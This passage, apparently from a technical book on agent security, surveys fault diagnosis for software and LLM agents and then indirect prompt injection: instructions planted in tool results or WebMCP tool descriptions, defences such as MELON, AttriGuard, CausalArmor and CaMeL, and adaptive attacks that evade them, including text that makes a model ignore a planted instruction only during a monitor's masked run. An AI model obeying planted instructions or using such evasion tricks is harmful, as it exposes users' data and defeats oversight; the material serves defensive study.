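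AWDRAT starts from a model of the intended program that someone has to write in advance. The model divides the planner's work into steps. For each step, it specifies the conditions that must hold before and after, the function calls that mark the start and end, and the events allowed or prohibited in between. For example, loading an image involves reading a file but not connecting to an outside computer.

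From this model, AWDRAT generates wrappers, small pieces of code that surround parts of the program and report what passes through them. Some surround the planner's own functions, and others surround the system libraries that a program uses to write a file or open a network port. The attacker's code runs inside the C library, where the wrappers on the planner's functions cannot observe it. But that code must use the system libraries to reach the network, and the wrapper there blocks the connection and reports the attempt.

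A monitor uses these reports to track which step the planner has reached. It starts a diagnosis if a condition fails, if a prohibited event occurs, or if an event does not belong to any step in progress.

To diagnose a failure, AWDRAT gives each step a normal mode and one or more faulty ones, as de Kleer and Williams's program Sherlock does. It also describes the resources that each step uses, such as the image file and the planner's code files, and the attacks that could corrupt them. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability on each link, connects attacks to resources and resources to the behaviour of each step. Evidence that a step misbehaved therefore changes the probabilities for everything that could have caused the misbehaviour.

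When AWDRAT finds a set of modes that cannot all be true, it adds a node to the network that is true only if they all are, and fixes that node as false. In the image example, the set contains only the normal mode of the loading step, because a normal loading step does not open connections.

Suppose the image initially had a 1% chance of being corrupt and the code files had a 0.1% chance, and either, if corrupt, would hijack the loading step half the time. Once the normal mode is ruled out, the probability of corruption rises to about 91% for the image and 9% for the code files.

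AWDRAT stores these figures in a trust model that persists after the planner's current run, so they can serve as the starting probabilities for the next diagnosis.

To recover, AWDRAT restarts the planner, rebuilds the mission plan from backup copies, and looks for another way to load the image. A slower library written entirely in Java does the same job without the flaw, and a copy of the image in a different format might also work. AWDRAT chooses the method with the highest net expected benefit, much as the haulage agent did with its two weather services. If the code files were the part most likely to be compromised, it would switch to backup copies of them.

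### Fifty-nine simulated attacks

Balzer and colleagues tested AWDRAT with 59 simulated attacks. They inserted 24 into the planner's code by hand, launched 26 at random moments while the planner was running, and ran nine through a simulated corrupt image. AWDRAT detected and diagnosed 54 of them, or 91.5%.

| What the attack tried to do | Attempts | Detected and diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Change mission data through the planner's own functions | 16 | 11 |
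| Change mission data by a lower-level route | 13 | 13 |
| Open a network port | 11 | 11 |
| Write a file | 10 | 10 |
| Launch another program | 9 | 9 |

The researchers did not score recovery for 21 of the attacks because the wrappers had blocked them before they did any harm. AWDRAT detected 33 of the other 38 (86.8%) and recovered from all 33. It raised no false alarms.

All five missed attacks changed mission data through the planner's own functions, and the monitor recorded each one as a permitted call at a permitted time. In four, the inserted code called a function from inside a routine that normally calls it. In the fifth, a randomly timed attack happened to run while a legitimate routine was making the same call.

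The monitor could have caught the fifth attack by recording which thread made each call. To catch the other four, AWDRAT would have needed wrappers further out, where the user's clicks enter the planner. An attacker could then have targeted the code that handles the clicks, although outside testers thought this would take more than a reasonable effort.

The 91.5% figure comes from attacks that AWDRAT's designers wrote against a single program, and those attacks were not allowed to target AWDRAT itself. For the image attack, they used one of AWDRAT's wrappers to simulate a malicious image instead of building one. They also acknowledge that an attack could have written to the planner's permitted folders without detection, and that they did not try this.

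The outside team, from Raba Technologies, had much more success against AWDRAT in October 2005, before these tests. Ten of its 25 prepared attacks were run and scored, and AWDRAT stopped only two of them. The designers had installed the system-library wrappers incorrectly, which disabled every defence that relied on them. They also conceded several losses to attacks they had never designed AWDRAT to stop. The results of this exercise and the later tests are hard to combine into one estimate, but the exercise shows that a single installation mistake can disable much of such a defence.

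### Asking a language model to name the fault

The mission planner follows a fixed design, so its designers could write down what each step should do. Because a language-model agent chooses its steps as it goes, researchers often give the record of a run to another language model and ask it what went wrong.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaosBench, a benchmark that tests how well models diagnose faults in multi-agent systems. They used five such systems, which did tasks like querying a database or assessing job applicants. They injected one of ten types of fault into each of 250 runs and left another 25 runs healthy. Some faults made a tool fail, respond 15 seconds late or return altered output. Others sent a message to the wrong agent, overfilled a model's input, or bypassed a guardrail, a check that should block forbidden requests. The researchers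 removed anything that would reveal the injection from the record of each run, then had five models diagnose the run from that record.

The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right type of fault 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component 31% of the time and got both right 22% of the time. Four smaller Qwen models identified the right component 20% to 27% of the time and got both right 8% to 16% of the time. Even with three guesses, no model identified the right component more than 45% of the time.

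As in the earlier studies of wrong tool results, the models did best when there was an error message. Each model included a tool failure among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. For altered tool output, the fault most like a compromised tool, the best model guessed correctly in 5 of 25 cases. No model correctly guessed a bypassed guardrail more than once. The records showed only a short preview of each output, which may have hidden some alterations, but DeepSeek did no better overall with the complete records.

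The models also missed obvious evidence. One fault made an agent repeat the same tool call at least three times, and the record included a count of identical calls. DeepSeek listed this fault in only 2 of 25 cases. An automated audit, which knew which fault to look for, had already confirmed that the repeated calls were in the records. Simple rules might well beat the language models at detecting repeated calls and long delays, but Zhang and colleagues leave that comparison to later work.

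They also tested whether it helps the model to see a healthy run of the same task, which is something like AWDRAT's description of normal behaviour. With the healthy run, the largest of three Qwen models included the right fault among its top three guesses 10.7 points more often. The gain was 55 points for overfilled inputs and 35 points for slow tools. However, the three models did no better on bypassed guardrails, and their detection of altered output fell by 5 to 15 points.

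A healthy run shows how long a tool usually takes and how much text it usually returns, but not whether a plausible answer is true. It also doesn't help an agent detect a bypassed guardrail, because a working guardrail approves ordinary requests too. An agent would seldom have a healthy run of exactly the same task to compare against.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Other researchers try to find the agent and the step that caused a failure. A common test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people have marked both. The 126 short runs average 8.6 steps, and the 58 long ones average 50.

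AgentScope, Bi and colleagues' system that uses neural invariants, is the closest of these methods to AWDRAT. It converts the record into a graph that labels each step's purpose, action and result, and links each step to the steps it depends on. A language model then checks the graph for ten kinds of mistake, such as a badly formed tool call or a pointless repetition. AgentScope collects every violation it finds before choosing the one that best explains the failure.

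Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with two simpler methods, which give a language model the raw record either all at once or one step at a time. They tested the methods on Who&When and on their own AgentErrata, 303 runs into which they injected errors. The table shows how often AgentScope found the exact step, with the better of the two simpler methods in brackets.

| Model | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | AgentErrata |
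|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.6% (16.7%) | 22.4% (17.2%) | 30.0% (8.9%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.4% (25.4%) | 22.4% (24.1%) | 31.4% (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% (34.1%) | 25.9% (15.5%) | 35.0% (17.8%) |

AgentScope clearly outperforms other methods on the AgentErrata dataset, but that dataset contains the same ten kinds of mistake that AgentScope checks for. Its lead is smaller on Who&When and disappears with GPT-5.1. This is partly because Who&When generally labels the first mistake as the cause, while AgentScope chooses the one that did most to spoil the outcome, which often comes later in the same chain of errors.

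Bi and colleagues also report much higher scores when they count an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the marked one. AgentScope's highest is 77.8%, on the short runs, where one of the simpler methods scored 79.4%. But in a nine-step run, always naming the fifth step would be within three steps of seven of the nine possible answers, also 77.8%.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, which uses reviews to train the model that diagnoses failures. This model, the judge, first names an agent and a step as the source of the failure. Three reviewers, which are the same model with different instructions, then examine the run again and vote, and a vote counts for more when the reviewer reports more confidence. The researchers use the reviews to train the judge, which then diagnoses new runs by itself.

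With the small model Qwen-7B as the judge, AgentLocate found the responsible agent in 69.0% of short runs and the exact step in 38.1%. The best results from rival methods were 45.2% and 19.0%. On long runs, AgentLocate scored 62.5% and 16.7%, compared with 54.2% and 8.3% for the best rival results.

These gains are less certain than they look because, judging by the percentages, there were only 42 short test runs and 24 long ones. On the short runs, accuracy in naming the agent was 35.7% with one reviewer, 69.0% with three, 52.4% with five and 66.7% with seven. With so few runs, the true accuracy with three reviewers could easily be anywhere from 54% to 81%. There is no obvious reason for five reviewers to do so much worse than three, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

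### Why the wrong component gets the blame

An early mistake often becomes visible only later, when another component is at work. Xia and colleagues found that the component that several methods wrongly named was most often an agent that verifies answers or searches the web. These agents tend to act late in a run, when earlier mistakes first show. They were also among the most common true causes, so there was some reason to suspect them.

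In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in 83 failed runs of simulated banking tasks. In 78 of them, the agent had taken a wrong action or omitted a required one. The first such error came a median of four required steps before the final failure, and an average of 3.2 further violations followed it. A diagnosing model that blames the last error, or the part of the run with the most errors, will therefore often miss the cause.

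Agents also work from much looser specifications than the mission planner did. AWDRAT could treat a network connection as a violation because its model prohibited one. If a user asks an agent to find a suitable trailer, many sequences of steps would be acceptable, and a second search could be a mistake or a sensible precaution. Xia and colleagues note that even human annotators often disagree about which step caused a failure.

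AWDRAT's diagnosis relied on events that its own wrappers recorded, but much of the text in the record of an agent's run comes from the tools that the diagnosing model has to assess. A compromised weather tool could add a false note to its forecast saying that the route planner had sent it the wrong coordinates, and the diagnosing model might then wrongly identify the route planner as the fault. AgentChaosBench, Who&When and AgentErrata do not test for this, since none of them plants text to mislead the diagnosing model.

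### Trying again after a diagnosis

A diagnosis is useful only if it helps the agent complete the task. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 261 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. An agent using Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of them, and they let it retry each failed task up to three times.

| Help given before another attempt | Failed tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 53 (43.1%) |
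| An assessment of the final result | 48 (39.0%) |
| The agent's own reflections | 55 (44.7%) |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 74 (60.2%) |
| AgentTether's diagnosis, plus corrections during the run | 85 (69.1%) |

AgentTether links the steps of a failed run in a graph and uses two detectors to find unusual steps. One compares the steps with patterns learned from 21,143 successful runs on other kinds of task, and the other compares them with the rest of the same run. A language model then uses the unusual steps to identify a cause and advise the agent on what to do differently.

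The agent often stopped following this advice partway through the next attempt. In tests without corrections during the run, 99% of attempts followed the advice at first, 71% still did by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half did by the thirteenth. AgentTether monitors the new attempt and adds a correction when the agent departs from the advice. In the banking tasks, adding these corrections repaired 13 runs that the diagnosis alone had not, but three runs that the diagnosis alone had repaired failed when corrections were added.

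AgentTether still located errors only roughly. In the 78 banking failures, its top suspect was a median of 5.5 steps from the first wrong action, barely better than the 6.0 for a method that favours recent steps. However, removing the detector trained on successful runs cut the share of failed tasks it repaired from 69.1% to 46.3%. An approximate location may be enough for an agent that is about to redo the whole task and can reconsider several steps, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which tool to drop.

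These repairs also required the researchers to know which runs had failed and the agent to be able to start the task again. Those conditions may not hold in ordinary use. After a real bank transfer, for example, the agent might have to recover the money before trying again. Most of the banking failures were the agent's own mistakes, such as leaving the amount out of a deposit, so better advice could fix them. But if a compromised tool keeps returning false results, the agent needs a different tool.

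### What an agent can borrow from AWDRAT

An agent's scaffolding can act as a wrapper because it handles every tool call and reply. It can keep a record that the tools cannot alter, and it can block actions that the current step does not need. For example, it could refuse a payment while the haulage agent is fetching a forecast. The firm can also copy other parts of AWDRAT by keeping a second weather service ready and saving both the details of each booking and how much it trusts each tool from one job to the next.

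AWDRAT's detailed diagnosis would be much harder to copy. AWDRAT had wrappers inside the planner, which helped it distinguish a corrupt image from corrupt code. With a remote tool, the scaffolding has only the request and the reply, so it can flag the whole tool as suspect but not a particular part. The scaffolding also cannot restore the publisher's server from a backup.

Writing the model of intended behaviour is another obstacle. AWDRAT's designers described a planner of roughly 30,000 lines in only 448, but the planner's design was undocumented, so they had to trace its function calls to learn how it worked. An agent's plan changes with each request, so a firm would probably have to write rules for common kinds of step, such as fetching a forecast or making a payment, instead of describing each job from start to finish.

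False data is even harder to detect. AWDRAT caught all 13 of the lower-level changes to mission data because it kept its own copy to compare against. The haulage agent has no such copy of the temperature in New York, so if the weather tool reports 72°F when it is really 34°F, the scaffolding records a normal reply to a permitted request, much like the five attacks that AWDRAT missed. A second source could still expose the error.

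The agent should also be careful about acting on a language model's diagnosis. In AgentChaosBench, DeepSeek named the wrong component more than two-thirds of the time, so an agent that replaced whichever component it named would usually keep using the faulty one. A wrong replacement may not matter much when switching is easy, such as between weather services. Otherwise, the agent should start by probing the named component rather than replacing it.

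### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Most tests of language-model agents use accidental faults or the agents' own mistakes, so their results may not carry over to deliberate attacks. Every run in Who&When had already failed, so the diagnosing model did not have to detect whether an error had occurred. An attacker who wants the seedlings to die will try to make the run look successful, and the firm may not look for a cause until the load arrives. The attacker may also be able to choose where the symptom appears, as in the freight example, where false charges from F made an uncompromised totaller appear to be at fault.

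Xia and colleagues found that methods designed to trace attacks do poorly on ordinary failures. On the short Who&When runs, two methods for tracing poisoned documents identified the responsible agent at most 33.3% of the time. They argue that attacks tend to leave detectable traces, while ordinary failures come from small mistakes and poor coordination. If so, a method trained on ordinary failures could also do poorly against attacks, but they did not test this.

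AWDRAT's test used hostile actions, but 26 of the 59 attacks came at random moments. Only one of those 26 escaped detection, because it happened to coincide with a legitimate call to the same function. An attacker who knew the planner could have timed every attack to coincide with such a call.

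## Instructions hidden in tool results

A weather service asked for the temperature in New York should return only weather data. If its reply also contains an instruction to email the firm's customer list to a stranger, the reply contradicts the agent's behaviour model of the service, whether or not the temperature is correct. In one way, the instruction is easier to detect than a false temperature, because the agent can recognise it without knowing anything about New York's weather. However, the language model that should detect the instruction may follow it instead.

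*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aims of indirect prompt injection. One is to get the agent to use a tool the task does not need, such as a payment tool when the user asked for a forecast. The other is to change the details of a call the task does need, such as the address for a booking confirmation. The altered call is generally harder to stop, because a list of permitted tools would allow it.

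### Why language models follow planted instructions

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The scaffolding can mark where a tool result begins and ends, but the marks are also text, and the model follows them only to the extent that it was trained to. Google (2026) therefore tells developers of browser agents that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

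Training helps most against familiar wording. He and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. The model carried out the planted task in 1.5% of cases when the text used the well-known trick of telling it to ignore its previous instructions, and in 33% of cases when the text imitated a message from the user.

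*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) traces the influence of planted instructions inside two open models. The researchers altered each model's internal activity at different points in the text and measured how often AgentDojo attacks still succeeded. Altering it at the planted passage, or just before the model chose its action, cut the success rate by 50 to 56 percentage points. The same change at a random word changed the rate by about one point. So the planted passage drives the action, and a defender could in principle trace the action back to it. But the researchers already knew where the passage was, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

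### Hostile descriptions and hostile content

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an AI agent in the visitor's browser. The agent may be working in the visitor's logged-in accounts, so a planted instruction could have serious effects. Google's guidance for agent developers, published in June 2026, describes two attacks. In a "malicious manifest", a website hides instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description. In a "contaminated output", an otherwise trustworthy site returns instructions that someone else wrote, for example in a user comment.

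An instruction hidden in a tool's name or description is strong evidence against the site, because the site normally writes both. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose name hides a demand for the user's location. An instruction in the tool's output is more ambiguous evidence, because either the site or an outsider may have written it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, content from other companies embedded in a page, and user reviews as places where such instructions can appear.

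The agent receives a tool's description before it calls the tool, so the scaffolding can check the description once and again whenever it changes, but the scaffolding has to check the output of every call.

A companion guide for website developers, also from Google (2026), recommends limiting tool descriptions to 500 characters and outputs to 1,500. It also asks these developers to label tools that return outsiders' text and tools with serious effects, such as payments. Agent developers can then mark off the untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. They can put tags around the text, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can end the marked section early by including it in the planted passage. Converting the text to Base64, a code of letters, digits and a few symbols, prevents this but makes the text about a third longer.

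A hostile site can leave the labels off. A model that follows Google's sample instruction avoids this problem by treating everything WebMCP tools return as untrusted.

### Checking the returned text

The most direct defence is a classifier, a program that reads each tool result and estimates how likely it is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate is above a threshold, the scaffolding withholds the text from the agent. This takes little compute because a small model can do it in one reading.

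In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a classifier called PIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 16.9% to 0.9%. But the agent's completion rate on tasks with no attack fell from 57.6% to 34.8%. The classifier probably withheld harmless text that the agent needed.

A general language model can detect hidden instructions with fewer false alarms than a trained classifier. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with a classifier that raised false alarms on 62% of harmless tasks, and GPT-4o raised none. But the system stopped the whole run at each alarm, so agents with the GPT-4o detector finished only 21% of their users' tasks when under attack, compared with 69% for undefended agents. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agents' work could therefore do so by planting text that sets off the detector.

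PromptArmor avoids much of this problem by having a language model remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest. In tests by He and colleagues, PromptArmor cut the attack success rate to 0.5%, while the agent completed 54.3% of ordinary tasks.

These methods identify a source only in the sense that an alarm points to particular text. They do not show whether that text would have changed what the agent did.

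### Checking whether an action serves the request

Another approach examines the proposed action instead of the text. Google recommends a "critic", a second language model that receives the user's request and the proposed tool call and checks whether the call fits the request. The critic usually does not receive the text that tools return, so a planted instruction is unlikely to affect the check. This adds roughly one short model call per action. Google gives no success rates.

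Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which a model chooses the necessary tools before the task begins and the software blocks the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from 16.1% to 2.3%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 66.0%. With two other models, the filter blocked nearly every tool, and agents completed only 4.1% of ordinary tasks.

A tool filter cannot stop an instruction that changes the recipient of an email the agent was already going to send. A critic might, but only if the request makes clear who the recipient should be. Neither method identifies the source of a bad action. If the haulage agent tries to make a payment when the user asked for a forecast, the critic can block the payment, but this doesn't show that there was an attack, because the agent might have made the same mistake without one.

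### Running the agent again with the request masked

MELON directly tests what caused an agent's action. Suppose a user asks the haulage agent to check the weather and book a suitable trailer, and the weather reply contains an instruction to email out the customer list. If the agent proposes sending the email, MELON checks whether it would have proposed it without the user's request.

1. **Ordinary run.** The model receives the request and all the tool results so far, and proposes its next tool call.
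2. **Masked run.** The same model receives the same results, joined into one text, but a neutral task replaces the user's request. It asks the model to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it.
3. **Record.** The scaffolding stores every tool call that the masked run proposes, without executing it.
4. **Compare.** The scaffolding converts the calls to embeddings and compares the proposed call with all the stored ones. If any similarity is above 0.8, it stops the agent.

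The agent proposes the email in both runs, so the returned text must be enough to cause it. A trailer booking would appear only in the ordinary run, because a weather report contains no instruction to book one. The record is necessary because in the ordinary run the agent may finish the user's task before it turns to the planted one, and so propose the email several steps later than it did in the masked run.

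With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four known attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. It runs the agent twice, which roughly doubles the cost of model calls, though the two runs can happen at the same time. The agent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 80.4%.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks, or 9.3%. If attackers targeted 1 task in 1,000, that rate would produce about 93 false alarms for each real attack. In all nine cases, the user had asked the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these requests a real risk. A firm that never makes such requests might have far fewer false alarms.

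Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the planted text changed only what the agent told the user, for example by making it recommend an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it could not detect these attacks.

### Finding which result caused the action

A match in MELON points to the returned text but not to a particular tool result, because the masked run receives all the results together. AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own system, has the same limitation. It keeps the user's request and weakens the results instead. For example, a language model rewrites "You should send the report" as a statement that the text recommends sending the report. It also turns structured data into ordinary sentences. The agent then repeats the step with the rewritten results, and AttriGuard allows the original call only if the agent makes an equivalent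 one. A trailer booking should still be allowed, because the repeated step includes both the request and the forecast.

The table shows He and colleagues' results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first column of figures is an average over four known attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per task under attack | What an alarm points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11 s | – |
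| PIGuard | 0.9% | 34.8% | 7 s | The text it scored |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 54.3% | 21 s | The passage it removed |
| MELON | 0.3% | 54.3% | 17 s | The returned text as a whole |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 67.4% | 32 s | The returned text as a whole |

The agent completed nine more of the 92 ordinary tasks with AttriGuard than it did undefended, a difference that may be due to chance. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3, it completed slightly fewer tasks with AttriGuard than without it.

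Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, identify the particular result by removing one piece of the input at a time. Before the agent takes a risky action *Y*, such as sending a message, their system calculates the influence of each piece *X*:

influence of *X* = log P(*Y* given everything) − log P(*Y* given everything except *X*)

The method divides each influence score by the length of the action's text, which does not change the ranking. It then raises an alarm if any tool result influenced the action more than the user's request did. Many commercial models do not provide the necessary probabilities, so a smaller model estimates them, processing all the versions in one batch.

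Suppose the haulage agent proposes to email out the customer list, and the smaller model gives this action a probability of 0.90.

| Piece removed | Probability of the email | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Weather reply | 0.001 | 6.8 |
| Route result | 0.90 | 0 |

The weather reply had by far the most influence. CausalArmor has a language model remove the instruction from that reply, and the agent then chooses its action again. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after receiving the reply, because that reasoning may repeat the instruction. When Kim and colleagues skipped this deletion, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

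They also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, where an attacker observes the conversation and writes new instructions tailored to it in a shop's catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73.6% to 71.0% and made tasks take 38% longer.

Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker might spread the influence over several passages. Suppose the weather reply and the route result both contain the instruction, and either alone is enough to trigger the email. Removing one might lower the probability of the email only from 0.90 to 0.88. That influence of 0.02 is less than the influence of the user's request, so CausalArmor would clear both results. This resembles the freight bill, where some explanations needed two faulty components at once. Removing the results in pairs would expose the attack,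 but with ten results there are 45 pairs to test.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The tests on AgentDojo used fixed wordings that were already public. An attacker who knows about a defence can keep rewriting the planted text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 12 defences against planted instructions or users seeking forbidden content. One method had a language model propose variations, scored each by how well it worked, and built on the best. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

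Over 90% of the attacks got past each of three classifiers, and 71% got past the fourth, PIGuard. The successful passages often looked like routine business. One presented deleting a file as company policy after any calendar change. It was about 200 characters long, which would fit easily within Google's recommended limit for tool output. A classifier strict enough to catch notes like this would also block many genuine ones.

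Against MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. When the researchers supplied that information, the search found text that told the model to ignore the planted instruction if it was only summarising. This raised the success rate to 95%, because the masked run then proposes no matching call and MELON does not detect the attack. A compromised tool might similarly behave differently when given a test sum.

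Zhu and colleagues proposed combining many masked runs, each with a different neutral task, to make MELON more reliable. If harmless calls have an average similarity of 0.3, hostile ones average 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, a standard inequality limits each kind of error to e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, with 100 runs. But this holds only if the runs err independently, and a passage that becomes harmless under every neutral task would defeat all 100.

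He and colleagues ran a similar search on 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker knew the defence, was told which calls it blocked, and had 200 attempts per case.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

AttriGuard's result did not change when the attacker had 500 attempts. A test of what caused an action is plausibly harder to evade than a test of wording. Still, 6.6% is only four cases out of 61, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. AttriGuard's designers also ran the attack themselves, and outside attackers might well do better. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' tests, human attackers as a group succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

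Defenders reply that few real attackers know this much. An outsider who plants text on a weather page usually does not know the user's request and cannot see which calls the scaffolding blocks. He et al. call such a well-informed attacker unlikely and treat the test as a stress test. This is a fair point about one firm's private system, but an attacker could practise on their own copy of a widely sold agent.

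Defenders also recommend several layers of protection. Kim and colleagues suggest combining CausalArmor with narrow permissions and user confirmation, and keeping the smaller model's identity secret. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, but their own attacks could get past several stacked detectors at once. The best layer to add is therefore probably not another detector.

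### Rates for recent models

Newer models resist planted instructions better, but no published attack success rate is low enough for an agent to rely on that resistance alone. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites OpenAI's August 2026 figures for three versions of GPT-5.6, which show that instructions hidden in content such as emails, web pages and tool responses succeeded in 2.9% to 3.8% of attempts. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against one version in about 0.05% of attempts. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

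The success rate for one attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker may be able to try many times. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. That the measured rate was only 63% suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

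The agent's environment matters even more. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These tests differ too much from OpenAI's to show which company's models are safer.

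### Limiting what planted text can cause

Some researchers prefer to assume that planted instructions will sometimes get through, and to limit what those instructions can make an agent do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers who propose restricting agents so that they cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. On the same principle, Google advises restricting which websites an agent may contact and asking the user before important actions.

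CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two language models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a complete plan, written as a short program, before any outside text arrives. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts particular facts from the outside text. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software applies fixed rules to these records to decide whether to allow the call.

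For the haulage agent, the plan might be:

1. Get the forecast for New York.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the temperature.
3. Book a heated trailer if the temperature is below 40°F, and an unheated one otherwise.
4. Email the confirmation to the customer's address in the firm's records.

If the forecast includes an instruction to email out the customer list, the plan has no step that would do so. The instruction might mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong temperature.

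A wrong value can still be dangerous. In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, the plan reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and emails him. A planted message could supply the attacker's address instead. CaMeL can stop this with a rule that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this is an advantage over a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the system. A sandbox that allows email would also allow a plausible email containing stolen data.

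CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs, including the order of its steps. It could reject a plan that makes a payment before getting approval for it, then have the privileged model write a better one.

He and colleagues found that none of the four known attacks succeeded against CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the agent completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57.6% without a defence. Tasks took an average of 165 seconds instead of 11 and used more than ten times as much input text. These figures come from the designers of a rival system, but a lower completion rate is to be expected, because a plan written in advance cannot adapt to something the agent discovers only from a tool result, such as a closed road.

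Under attack, CaMeL completed 42.5% of tasks and the undefended agent 42.7%, so CaMeL's disadvantage almost disappeared. Its lower completion rate without attacks is therefore easiest to justify where attacks are common or a single successful one would be disastrous. IPIGuard also plans first but is less strict, letting the agent use any read-only tool. In the same tests, it completed 73.9% of ordinary tasks, and 3.4% of attacks succeeded.

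CaMeL has no general defence against a false figure that contains no instruction. If the weather service reports 72°F instead of 34°F, the plan will book an unheated trailer. A rule could forbid outside values from influencing the booking, but then the agent could not use the forecast. MELON and AttriGuard do not solve this problem either, because the user's request and the false temperature together justify the booking. The firm still needs range checks or a second source, and it can use CaMeL's records to find which values need them.

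### Who to distrust afterwards

An agent that finds a planted instruction has to decide whether to distrust the passage, the site that published it or the tool that returned it. For example, a tool might fetch a page from a road-weather site where drivers can leave comments, and one of the comments might contain an instruction.

If the agent distrusts only the comment, it can delete it and keep using the forecast. This disrupts the firm least, and it is the right response if one outsider wrote the comment. But the same person can post another, and the agent will be no more careful when it reads that one.

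If the agent blames the site for an instruction hidden in a comment, it will trust the site's later pages less. That is reasonable if the site wrote the instruction or does nothing about such comments. But a site that cannot control its comments may still run accurate weather stations. The agent can keep separate trust scores for the comments and the temperatures, and keep using the temperatures while withholding the comments from the model.

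Blaming the tool has the widest effect, because the agent may stop using it for every site. This blame is usually right when the instruction is in the tool's own description. When the instruction is in the tool's output, the right response depends on whether outsiders can write any of that output.

Suppose 1 tool in 1,000 is compromised, and a compromised tool inserts an instruction into 10% of its replies. An honest tool that fetches public comments might pass on an instruction planted in a comment in 1 reply in 1,000. If a reply from such a tool contains an instruction, Bayes' rule gives a 9% chance that the tool is compromised. For a tool that returns only numbers from its owner's sensors, the rate for an honest tool might be 1 in a million, and an instruction in a reply would then mean a 99% chance that the tool is compromised.

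If the agent always blamed the tool, an attacker could also get the firm to drop an honest weather service just by posting a comment. The agent can instead delete the passage at once but require more evidence before it drops the site or the tool.

None of the detectors can provide all of that evidence. CausalArmor can identify the tool result that caused an action, but not the person who wrote the instruction. The scaffolding can record which page each passage came from and whether it was in a forecast or a comment. It can also fetch the same page through a different tool. If the instruction appears again, it probably came from the page. If it doesn't, the original tool may have added it, but the site may have deleted the comment between fetches or shown the two tools different text.

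## Judging retrieved documents against one another

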